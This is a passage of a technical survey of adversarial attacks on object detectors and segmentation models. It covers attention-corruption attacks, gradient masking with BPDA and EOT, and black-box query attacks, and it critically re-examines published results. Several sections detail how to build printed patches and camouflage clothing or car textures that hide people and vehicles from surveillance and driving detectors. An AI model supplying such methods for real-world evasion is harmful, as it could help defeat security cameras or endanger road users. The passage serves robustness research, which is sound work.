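| DETR-R101 dilated | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 10.2 |

With this patch size, the attention loss alone beat cross-entropy on all four models, although it doesn't use the detector's output. With the smallest patch, 48 × 48, it was worse than cross-entropy on one model and no better on another. Later comparisons list the 21.0% for DETR-R50 next to attacks that can change every pixel by up to 8/255, but these results aren't directly comparable because the patch covers only a corner of the image and its colour changes are unlimited.

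Many newer detectors, including DINO, use deformable attention, in which each query attends to only a few locations predicted from the query itself, so a single patch can't attract every query. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, 2025) uses two patches, one to redirect attention and another to receive it and carry the harmful pattern. Together they reduced AP on COCO to zero.

### Scrambling the encoder's attention

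Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, attack the attention logits without a patch. They first run the detector on the clean image and select the tokens inside any box with a confidence above 0.5. For each of these tokens and each of the attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, they take the clean row of logits and construct a corrupted row $Z^\star$. PGD then minimises the squared distance to it:

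$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{h,\,t,\,s} \big( Z_{h,t,s}(x+\delta) - Z^\star_{h,t,s} \big)^2$$

Here $h$ is the head, $t$ the selected token that reads, $s$ the token it reads from, and $N$ the number of terms in the sum. The corrupted rows stay fixed throughout the attack. The loss contains no classes or boxes, so Hungarian matching has no effect on it.

Jayasundara and colleagues tried four kinds of corruption. The table shows what each would do to a row of logits (4, 2, 1, 0), and the mAP left on COCO with a budget of 8/255 and 10 iterations:

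| Corruption | Corrupted row | DETR-R50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean image) | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| dispersion: all logits equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| re-ranking: order reversed | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| peak suppression: only the lowest stands out | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| permutation: random shuffle | e.g. 1, 4, 0, 2 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

Random noise of the same size left 39.9% and 56.2%. Attacking the logits was much more effective than aiming for the same dispersion in the weights after softmax, which left DETR-R50 with 7.96% instead of 0.97%. This is a little surprising, because the logit loss penalizes even rows that already spread attention evenly. A row of (5, 5, 5, 5), for example, has a squared distance of 25 from the target. The stronger gradient evidently matters more than this unnecessary penalty.

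The paper compares its 0.97% and 1.44% with AFOG's 4.1% and 7.3%, which it treats as the strongest earlier results. But AFOG's vanishing version had already reduced the Swin-L model to 2.4%, and the 1.44% comes from the corruption that worked best on that model. With dispersion throughout, the comparison looks quite different:

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG, vanishing | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
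| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Dispersion is clearly the strongest attack on the two DETR models, in which every token attends to every other. On the five DINO models, which use deformable attention, dispersion leaves 1.6 to 2.8 times as much mAP as the vanishing attack. Re-ranking might close that gap, as it does on Swin-L.

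Jayasundara and colleagues conclude from the four corruptions that the weakness lies in the attention, but their experiments don't isolate it. The attack can change the attention logits only by changing the features that enter the encoder, and the values come from the same features. The detector may therefore fail because its attention is disrupted, because its features are damaged, or for both reasons. Feeding the clean attention weights back into the attacked model would help separate the two. Attacking any one of the six encoder layers left DETR-R50 with at most 7.4%, and the last layer was the most effective target. A similar attack on the backbone's features would show whether attention is a more effective target than other parts of the model.

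### What ten iterations can measure

With a step of 2/255, a colour value needs eight steps to cross from one end of an 8/255 budget to the other, so ten iterations leave little time to correct a wrong start. Most of the models above score near zero even after so few steps, which means they are certainly vulnerable. A higher score is much harder to interpret. DETA kept 25.6% under AFOG but only 3.7% under the vanishing loss after the same ten steps, so the 25.6% is not good evidence of partial robustness.

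The same caution applies to ranking attacks. A three-point lead after ten iterations shows that one loss works faster, but the slower one might catch up within 300. Jayasundara and colleagues report that their attack on DETR-R50 stayed ahead of AFOG as they varied the number of iterations, and that it beat AFOG's full run with half the iterations. Speed is useful in adversarial training, which has to attack many images. For judging a model's robustness, the model's score once further iterations no longer lower it is more informative.

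### Transfer to and from convolutional detectors

Nazeri and colleagues measure transfer as the AP lost by the target model divided by the AP lost by the model used to compute the noise. PGD noise computed on DETR-R50 transferred to three other DETR models at rates of 106–109%, meaning they lost slightly more AP than DETR-R50 did. The transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was 54.8%, which they call limited.

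They also conclude that FGSM transfers best to Faster R-CNN, but a ratio can be high simply because the attack did little damage to its source. Multiplying each rate by the AP lost on DETR-R50 gives the loss in points:

| Attack on DETR-R50 | AP lost by DETR-R50 | Transfer rate | AP lost by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.7 | 66.9% | 8.5 |
| PGD | 32.5 | 54.8% | 17.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 31.5 | 66.7% | 21.0 |
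| With decoder losses | 33.6 | 43.5% | 14.6 |

FGSM does the least harm of the four attacks. The other three lower the score of a detector with a different design by 15 to 21 points, which is a lot for a transfer that is supposed to be weak. Both detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone, which probably helps the attacks transfer.

Other results also suggest that transfer depends on the backbone. In tests by Jayasundara and colleagues, noise generated on DETR-R50 reduced a DINO with the same backbone from 49.2% to 12.19%, even though the two models use different kinds of attention. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, attacks still transfer between backbones of different depths, but transfer is weaker between a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and one with a Swin backbone. In the other direction, Yahn and colleagues tested DAG, an early attack on proposals,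 as a transfer attack with twice AFOG's budget. It left DETR-R50 with 28.6% and a Swin-based detector with 50.7%.

Patches also transfer unequally between detection transformers and YOLO models. In *AdvSerial* (2026), which tests patches against pedestrian detectors, patches made using Deformable DETR fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches made using YOLO models fooled Deformable DETR between 16% and 62% of the time. The paper attributes this difference to the models' detection heads and training objectives. A shared backbone can't explain it by itself, because the backbone is shared whichever model the patch is made on.

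## What can be done when the model's own gradient is zero, misleading or random?

A good surrogate loss does not help if backpropagating it through the model gives a gradient that is zero, misleading or random. The attack can then fail even though adversarial images exist within the allowed perturbation size. This is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences of image classifiers from a single conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. The attacks described below broke six of these completely and one partly.

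The remedy depends on what has happened to the gradient:

| Gradient | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| zero | rounding, compression, hard selection | keep the true step in the forward pass and use a smooth stand-in in the backward pass |
| vanishing | overconfident outputs, very long computations | change the loss, or bypass the step that shrinks the gradient |
| random | random processing, changing camera views | average the gradient over many samples |

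### Rounding and other hard steps

A defence might round every colour value to one of five levels (0, 64, 128, 192 or 255) before the image reaches the network. A red value of 91 becomes 64. Raising it to 92 still gives 64, so the loss doesn't change and its gradient is zero.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) uses the true rounding step $g$ to compute the model's output, but replaces it with a differentiable function when computing the gradient. Since $g(x)$ is roughly equal to $x$, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

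$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attacker computes the network's gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. Suppose the budget is 8/255, the step is 2/255, and the gradient at 64 is positive. The first two steps raise the red value from 91 to 93 and then 95, but the network still receives 64. The third step raises it to 97, past the halfway point of 96, and the network receives 128. Rounding can therefore block a perturbation or magnify it, in this case from 6 levels to 64.

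Using the identity in place of rounding sometimes gives a misleading gradient. For example, a red value of 70 can only move between 62 and 78, and every value in that range rounds to 64, yet the identity still gives it a nonzero gradient. If colour values are evenly spread, about three-quarters of them are too far from a halfway point between levels to change level. Moving them does no harm here because each colour value has its own limit, but these useless changes would count towards a limit on the total change.

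A worse problem is that the gradient at 64 describes small changes, but the value actually jumps to 128. The loss might rise just above 64 but be lower at 128 than at 64. If the gradient at 128 then points back down, the attack moves the value back and forth across 96. Keeping the best image found instead of the last one limits the harm.

Using the identity in both the forward and backward passes would be simpler, but the attack would then optimise against a model without the defence. It might lower the red value from 91 to 83 and record a higher loss, even though the defended network would still receive 64. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the defence step in both passes made the attack many times weaker or completely ineffective. Even when used correctly, BPDA often needs extra iterations because each step follows a slightly inaccurate gradient.

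"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacked JPEG compression and rounding to fewer colour levels by replacing each with the identity function in the backward pass. These were two of five input transformations, the strongest of which had kept accuracy above 60% on ImageNet. BPDA reduced that accuracy to 0%, with gradients averaged over random draws where the transformation was random.

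Sometimes the non-differentiable step is in the attack itself. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) designs camouflage clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors, and fills each cell of the pattern with one of 76 tiles. Suppose a cell has three candidate tiles with softmax probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forward pass uses only the first tile, but the backward pass uses the gradient of the probabilities, so the probabilities of the other two can still rise. Random noise in the scores makes the search try different tiles. The method also sharpens the softmax over time, which brings the probabilities closer to the single-tile choice in the forward pass.

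### Overconfidence that looks like robustness

Many segmentation models of the 2010s ended in a conditional random field (CRF), which encourages pixels that are close together or similar in colour to share a label. Arnab and colleagues compared FCN8s, a fully convolutional network, with CRF-RNN, which adds a CRF to the same network as a final layer. On PASCAL VOC, CRF-RNN was noticeably more robust to both single-step and iterative untargeted attacks.

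Increasing the CRF's smoothing, which might be expected to remove errors caused by the noise, did not make the model more robust. Robustness was instead associated with confidence. The average probability of the top class was 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN8s, and entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.025 nats for CRF-RNN and 0.13 for FCN8s.

With cross-entropy, a few uncertain or already misclassified pixels determine nearly all the gradient's signs, because a pixel with a true-class probability of 0.9999 contributes about a thousandth as much to the gradient as a pixel at 0.9. This happens on any segmentation model, and overconfidence makes it worse. Arnab and colleagues give a different explanation, that confident predictions give a small loss and therefore a weak gradient. But their attacks use only the gradient's signs, which don't depend on its size, so this can't be the whole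 explanation, and the uneven confidence of different pixels probably matters more.

Two tests showed that the CRF was masking the gradient. In the first, noise computed on plain FCN8s did more damage to CRF-RNN than noise computed on CRF-RNN itself. If CRF-RNN's own gradients were useful, the noise computed from them should have done more damage. The second test used targeted attacks, which pushed each pixel towards its least likely class. The probability of that class is close to zero, so the loss is high and its gradient is strong. Under these attacks, CRF-RNN and FCN8s barely differed in robustness. The results were similar for DeepLab v2, where the CRF was a separate step added after training.

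An attacker can therefore change the loss or leave the CRF out of the gradient. The transfer test also left the CRF out of the forward pass, so the attack ignored its effect on the labels. A BPDA attack would keep the CRF in the forward pass and might do better, but Arnab and colleagues didn't try this. People used the CRF to make segmentation more accurate, not as a defence, so gradient masking can arise by accident.

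Very long computations can also make gradients vanish. PixelDefend, one of the nine defences from 2018, cleans up an image by moving it towards images that a generative model rates as likely. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack and dismissed the possibility of attacking the whole process, partly because of vanishing gradients. BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also describe reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches only among images that the clean-up step would leave unchanged, so the attack doesn't need a gradient through that step.

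Two defences for segmentation remove noise from the image before passing it to an ordinary model. One uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and the other uses a Wiener filter, a classical method of noise reduction. Croce and colleagues point out that the designers tested these defences only with attacks of limited budget, and that stronger attacks had already defeated similar defences for classifiers. An autoencoder is differentiable, so an attacker can usually compute the gradient through it. For either defence, the cleaned image closely resembles the original, so an attacker can reasonably treat the cleaning step as the identity function when computing the gradient. Until someone tries these attacks, the published results are weak evidence that either defence is robust.

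### Averaging over random transformations

If a defence blurs each image by a random amount, the gradient from one run may be useless for the next. A printed pattern poses the same problem because it is photographed from a different angle and in different light each time. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed expectation over transformation (EOT) for printed objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints.

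EOT optimises the average loss over a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $k$ random samples:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)),y\big)$$

If one entry of the gradient has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across transformations, its average over $k$ sampled transformations has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many samples. Suppose the gradient for one pixel's red value has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is roughly normal, a single sample gives the right sign 58% of the time, an average of ten samples 74% and an average of a hundred 98%. PGD can use fewer samples per step because errors partly cancel over many steps.

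An attack on a randomised defence should draw new random samples at every step. One 2018 defence randomly resized each image and added a border. Its designers attacked it with a small, fixed set of these changes, and accuracy stayed at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues drew new changes at every step and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten random runs.

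Arnab and colleagues obtained similar results for segmentation. They applied four random transformations to the input of DeepLab v2 and attacked with a budget of 8/255, averaging over ten samples per step. JPEG isn't differentiable, so they combined EOT with the identity in the backward pass. The table gives the mIoU left on PASCAL VOC, where the clean score is 73.9%:

| Random transformation | Attack ignores it | Attack averages over it |
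|---|---|---|
| none | 15.5 | – |
| JPEG compression | 47.7 | 19.7 |
| blur | 43.5 | 18.4 |
| colour jitter | 33.5 | 15.7 |
| conversion to greyscale | 25.2 | 13.6 |

Most of the apparent protection disappears once the attack accounts for the transformation. The few points of protection that remain for JPEG may not be real either. Noise averaged over colour jitter left the JPEG-protected model with only 17.2%, a lower score than under the attack designed for JPEG, so the JPEG attack could clearly be stronger.

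### Printed patches

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used random transformations to design a printed patch, about 40 cm square, that hides the person holding it from YOLOv2. They first ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the patch onto each person it found. Before pasting, they rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise and changed its brightness and contrast, all at random. They then adjusted the patch's pixels to minimise

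$$L = \alpha \sum_{a} \min_{c \in C} |p_a - c| \;+\; \beta \sum_{a} \sqrt{v_a^2 + h_a^2} \;+\; L_{\text{obj}}$$

Here $p_a$ is the colour of pixel $a$ in the patch, $C$ is a set of colours that a printer can reproduce, and $v_a$ and $h_a$ are the differences between the pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. The first term adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour. A pixel with a red value of 210 would add 10 if the closest printable reds were 200 and 230. The second term, called total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera may not capture fine noise. The last term is the highest objectness score in the image.

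They also tried minimising the class score, and the product of the two scores. Recall, the share of people still detected, was 100% without a patch by construction, since the same detector had supplied the correct boxes:

| Patch | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| random noise | 87.14 |
| minimises class score | 77.58 |
| minimises objectness × class score | 39.31 |
| minimises objectness | 26.46 |

Lowering the class score tended to change the label instead of removing the box, and one patch that used the product of the scores came to resemble a teddy bear. These numbers come from patches pasted in digitally. Thys and colleagues report that a printed patch generally worked well in video tests, provided the person held it in the right position. The patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

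More recent patch attacks still use similar loss terms. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, keep a smoothness penalty but replace the list of printable colours with a penalty on very dark, very bright or nearly uniform patches.

### What differentiable rendering adds

A 3D renderer can show a person from the side or a car from above, which rotating and rescaling a flat patch can't do, and the attacker can compute gradients through the renderer. For a fixed shape, camera and light, a simple renderer makes each image pixel a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the rendered image is $Mx + b$ for a texture $x$. The gradient with respect to the texture is then $M^\top$ times the gradient with respect to the image. The attack that produced the 2017 turtle used this formula, with a new $M$ and $b$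 for each pose.

Conventional renderers also contain hard steps, since a surface either covers a pixel or doesn't. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces these with gradual transitions, using a sigmoid at edges and partial transparency where one surface hides another. Unlike BPDA, this changes the forward pass too. The gradual transitions may matter little for a texture on a fixed shape, because the rendered colours are already linear in the texture. Soft edges matter more if the attacker also wants to change the shape.

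Several methods from 2026 use Gaussian splatting, which builds a 3D object from many small, translucent blobs fitted to photographs. It renders realistic images quickly and is differentiable. However, a blob's colour can usually depend on the viewing direction, so an attack can create a different pattern for every angle, which real paint could not reproduce. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by separating an object's surface colour from the light that falls on it. The attack changes only the surface colour, while the simulation varies the lighting.

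They also change how the attack samples views, because a good average can hide a bad view. Suppose a camouflaged car has a detection confidence of 0.1 from nine angles and 0.9 from a tenth, for an average of 0.18. A second pattern gives 0.2 from every angle. EOT prefers the first, although the detector would find that car from the tenth angle. Lou and colleagues keep a running average $s_i$ of the loss for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and sample combinations in proportion to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. If the running averages are up to date, this amounts to minimising

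$$\tau \log \sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$$

which gives extra weight to large losses. With their setting of $\tau = 1$, the first pattern scores 2.52 and the second 2.50, so the attack now prefers the second. The margin is small because the tenth angle comes up only 2.2 times as often as each of the others. A lower $\tau$ would bring the attack closer to optimising the worst view.

Lou and colleagues computed a car camouflage using YOLOv3 and tested it in a driving simulator with different weather, distances and angles. Averaged over YOLOv3 and five other detectors, AP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 fell from 61.3% to 6.8%. Their previous method, without relighting or the new sampling, lowered it to 15.7%. The camouflage was much less effective against two larger detectors, lowering AP from 89.9% to 74.2% for DINO and from 93.9% to 67.5% for GLIP. The physical tests used a 1:24 scale model car.

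Wang and colleagues rendered a person from many angles and counted how often YOLOv5 missed them. Their tiled clothing succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a flat patch of the kind that Thys and colleagues made and 12.8% for random camouflage. Much of the gain over the flat patch comes from coverage. Repeating that patch over all the clothing raised its success rate to 62.1%, and a newer patch repeated in the same way reached 97.2%. Learning the arrangement of the tiles therefore added little to the success rate in this test, although it does make the clothing look more natural.

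The tiled clothing's success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. Random camouflage also evaded detection 32.2% of the time at 9 metres, so the attack does not account for all the missed detections at that distance. Most such results come from simulation because real-world testing is exceptionally costly, as Nguyen and colleagues note. *VFACamou* (2026) extends the approach to clothing meant to evade drones, whose viewpoint and lighting change continuously.

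### Checks that expose masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- a single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one;
- an attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed;
- random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget doesn't increase the damage.

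Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, showed the second sign. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack. Adversarial images computed on a different model lowered that to 67%. BPDA reduced it to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Attacks that estimate gradients from the model's outputs can serve as a similar check.

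A budget test is easy to run, but the expected result is less obvious for dense prediction. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. A detector then has nothing to find, so mAP should be about zero. A segmentation model would give every grey image the same label map. If that map were all background, most pixels on PASCAL VOC would still be correct, though mIoU would be close to zero. Pixel accuracy should approach zero only at larger budgets, when the attacker can replace the image with a different scene. The robust UPerNet that Croce and colleagues attacked with masked cross-entropy passes the simpler check that a larger budget should do more damage, since its accuracy falls steeply between 4/255 and 12/255.

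Random sampling is less useful for dense prediction than for classification. Random noise might flip one label by luck but is very unlikely to flip 100,000 at once, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the gradients are reliable.

A warning sign can also come from a badly tuned attack on an undefended model. On Cityscapes, with a budget of 32/255, Arnab and colleagues reduced an ordinary PSPNet to 1.9% mIoU with one FGSM step but only to 4.3% with the iterative version. They suspected the dataset, but their iterative attack took 36 steps of 1/255, barely enough to reach the edge of the budget, and used cross-entropy, which favours pixels that are already wrong. At 8/255, the iterative attack was clearly stronger, reducing mIoU to 8.9%, against 16.0% for FGSM.

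Passing all five checks doesn't prove a model is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list misses some cases of masking, though researchers had begun to treat it as sufficient. They focus on defences that inject random noise into the network. To test such a defence, one can increase the number of EOT samples until accuracy stops falling. More generally, Athalye and colleagues recommend designing attacks for the specific defence once it is complete, running several of them, and counting the most damaging result for each image.

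## How can a model be attacked without its gradients?

Companies that offer detection or segmentation as a service rarely publish the weights, so an attacker can't backpropagate through the model. The attacker must instead either submit images to the attacked model, called the victim, or use a substitute model.

### Measuring one colour value at a time

Each submitted image is a query. The most direct way to estimate a gradient from queries is finite differences. The attacker raises one colour value slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the loss:

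$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 at colour value $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and $h$ is a small number. A 512 × 1024 colour image has about 1.6 million colour values. Raising each value in turn and comparing the result with that for the unchanged image takes one query per value. The more accurate two-sided formula takes two, or 3.1 million in total. At ten milliseconds per query, the two-sided formula needs almost nine hours for a single PGD step.

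*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applied the two-sided formula to image classifiers and made it practical by never computing the whole gradient. It estimates the gradient for 128 randomly chosen values at a time and updates only those. On large images, it starts with a coarse 32 × 32 noise pattern enlarged to the size of the image, then moves to finer patterns. Its step $h$ is 0.0001, or about a fortieth of one colour level if colours run from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file would round such a change away, so an attacker must use a much larger step if a service accepts only these files.

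### Random directions

An attacker can instead change every colour value at once in a random direction $u$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\, u_i$$

Each direction takes two queries, regardless of image size. If moving along $u_i$ raises the loss, the estimate shifts towards $u_i$, and over many directions the random parts cancel. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws the entries of $u$ from a normal distribution. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) makes each entry +1 or −1. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses SPSA but describes the choice between such methods as relatively unimportant.

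The variance supports that view. If the loss is roughly linear over the distance $\sigma$ and $g$ is the true gradient, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_j) = \frac{\|g\|^2 \pm g_j^2}{n}$$

with a plus for NES and a minus for SPSA. In a large image $g_j^2$ is usually tiny next to $\|g\|^2$, so the two methods are almost equally noisy. The error of every entry depends on the length of the whole gradient, because each measured change in the loss mixes the effects of all the colour values.

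Suppose all 1.6 million entries of the gradient have the same magnitude. With 1,000 directions (2,000 queries), the standard error of an entry is about 40 times the entry itself, and the estimated sign is right 51% of the time. PGD can still use such an estimate. Because 51% of the signs are right and 49% are wrong, a step raises a linear loss by about 2% as much as a step with the true gradient. A random step would not raise the loss on average.

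Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries to make an ImageNet classifier output a chosen wrong label, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. When the classifier returned only its top label, without a score, the median rose to 2.7 million. A tiny step doesn't change the label, so the researchers added random noise to many copies of the image and measured how often the classifier returned the target label. This fraction changes gradually as the image changes, but each estimate takes many queries.

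### Why many attacks stop estimating gradients

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) names random search as the other common approach. The attacker changes the image, submits it to the model, and keeps the change if the loss improves. NES uses most of its queries to estimate the gradient, while every query in random search tests an image that the attacker might keep. Because random search doesn't need a gradient, it can directly optimize a score with flat stretches, such as mIoU. It can also make changes as large as the perturbation budget allows.

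The best-known gradient-free attack is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which changes one randomly placed square of the image at a time and keeps the noise close to the allowed limit. On ImageNet classifiers, its untargeted version needed about a third to just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack with the same kind of limit.

### Stripes that break a segmentation model

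A segmentation service may return only a label map. Against a classifier that returns only labels, an attacker can start with a heavily distorted image that the model misclassifies and reduce the distortion while the label stays wrong. Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, point out that this fails for segmentation because reducing the noise lets mIoU recover. They instead start from the clean image and change it to lower the mIoU of the predicted label map. Computing mIoU requires a correct label map, although the model's own output on the clean image could probably be used instead.

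Changes also interfere with one another. Suppose a proposed change makes the model misclassify 400 more pixels in the left half of an image but returns 500 in the right half to their correct labels. A search that must accept or reject the whole change will reject it and lose the gain on the left.

The Discrete Linear Attack reduces the interference and the number of choices. It shifts every colour value up or down by the full budget and uses the same sign along an entire row or column, so the noise consists of stripes. A 512 × 1024 image then needs only 512 signs for horizontal stripes, or 1,024 for vertical ones. The attack uses the first fifth of its queries to test random stripes, alternating between the two orientations, and keeps the best pattern. It then tries flipping the signs of the whole pattern, each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps every flip that lowers mIoU. With 50 queries,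 it tests ten patterns and 40 flips.

Chen and colleagues tested it with a budget of 8/255 on 150 images from Cityscapes and 250 from ADE20K. The table gives the mIoU left after 50 queries. Bandits is an extension of NES that adds prior knowledge about gradients:

| Attack | PSPNet, Cityscapes | SegFormer, Cityscapes | PSPNet, ADE20K | SegFormer, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 77.83 | 80.43 | 37.68 | 43.74 |
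| NES | 48.34 | 58.00 | 26.57 | 36.35 |
| Square Attack | 48.47 | 56.71 | 26.87 | 35.43 |
| Bandits | 20.81 | 39.43 | 25.02 | 36.32 |
| Discrete Linear Attack | 2.14 | 18.12 | 10.19 | 28.91 |

Fifty queries allowed NES only about five steps, because it used ten queries for each gradient. But the Discrete Linear Attack was still far more effective after 200 queries, reducing PSPNet to 2.06%, compared with 47.40% for NES.

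The search seems to contribute little. With a limit of ten queries, only two of which used newly drawn stripes, the attack cut SegFormer's mIoU on Cityscapes to 18.89%, and 200 queries lowered it only to 17.78%. Stripes chosen almost at random therefore cause most of the drop. This makes the result more worrying for PSPNet and SegFormer, but it is weak evidence that the flipping procedure searches well.

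### Searching with only the final boxes

With detectors, the attacker usually sees only the boxes that survive NMS, and removing one of them may only bring back a box that NMS had suppressed. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents PRFA, an attack designed for this setting that uses the final boxes and the score of each box's top class. While that score is at least 0.9, the search tries to reduce the box's overlap with the true objects of its class. Below 0.9, it tries to lower the score.

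PRFA modifies Square Attack to search only where the detector finds objects. It also reverses the sign of half of each square, so that neighbouring parts of an object receive opposite noise. Liang and colleagues expect this to split the object into different boxes. PRFA tests up to four squares per query at first and reduces this to one as the search goes on.

They attacked 100 COCO images with a budget of about 13/255 and a limit of about 4,000 queries per image. FCOS and ATSS are one-stage detectors, and the scores are mAP in percent:

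| Detector | Clean | NES | Square Attack | PRFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 51 | 49 | 28 | 21 |
| ATSS | 54 | 52 | 23 | 20 |
| YOLOv3 | 45 | 41 | 25 | 24 |
| FCOS | 54 | 53 | 21 | 23 |

Random search clearly beats NES on all four detectors. PRFA's own additions matter less, and on FCOS PRFA is slightly weaker than plain Square Attack. With only 100 images, differences of one or two points may be due to chance. Liang and colleagues argue mathematically that testing several squares at once speeds up convergence, but their argument assumes a smooth loss, and a loss computed from the final boxes isn't smooth.

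### BlackCAtt: changing the pixels behind a detection

PRFA assumes that the best place to attack an object is inside its box. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, first identify which pixels cause the detection. Their tool, BlackCAtt, masks parts of the image and queries the detector until it finds a minimal sufficient set, a small set of pixels that still produces the detection when everything else is masked. On COCO, about 62% of these sets extended beyond the detector's box. For a cat on a sofa, the set might include part of the sofa.

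Changing only the pixels outside the box can therefore make a detector miss an object. In tests with simple one-step changes such as blur, this removed 3.3% of a YOLO model's detections, compared with 7.8% for changes inside the box. The successful changes outside the box were smaller, averaging about 950 pixels, compared with 3,000 for those inside.

The basic version of BlackCAtt uses only labels and boxes. If scores are available, it can also restrict other attacks to the causal pixels. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues restricted Square Attack this way, the share of detections it removed fell from 27.7% to 24.0%, while the share of colour values it changed fell from 98.7% to 7.2%. PRFA's success rate fell more, from 17.7% to 11.2%.

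The main benefit is therefore a less visible attack. Finding the pixels takes about 2,125 model calls per image, while the unrestricted Square Attack averaged 274 queries for the same task. However, an attacker can reuse the pixels for other attacks on the same image.

Many attacks fail, probably because a set that is sufficient for a detection may not be necessary for it. If a detector can recognise a cat from either its head or its body, it will still detect the cat after the head is destroyed. BlackCAtt finds only one sufficient set per object. Navaratnarajah and colleagues give the same explanation for the failures.

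### Patches chosen by score

By the variance formula, an attack should also need fewer queries if it changes fewer colour values. An 80 × 80 patch has 19,200 colour values, about 82 times fewer than a 512 × 1024 image. If the gradient entries are of similar size, an NES estimate for the patch has about a ninth of the relative error of one for the full image, with the same number of queries.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) uses NES in this way. Its attack, PatchBandit, also chooses where to put the patch. It predicts how promising each position is from features such as overlap with an object and local texture, and updates the prediction after each trial. It starts with a small patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls.

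An attack counted as successful if the confidence of the image's top class fell by at least 0.25 and ended at or below 0.10. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 but only 0.9% for Faster R-CNN.

Choosing positions by their features didn't clearly help. Without this step, the success rate was slightly higher on YOLOv5 (78.9%) and YOLOS (61.3%), and about the same on Faster R-CNN. The number of queries is uncertain, because the paper gives the median number for YOLOv5 as 49 in one place and 1,079 in another.

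### An ensemble tuned to its victim

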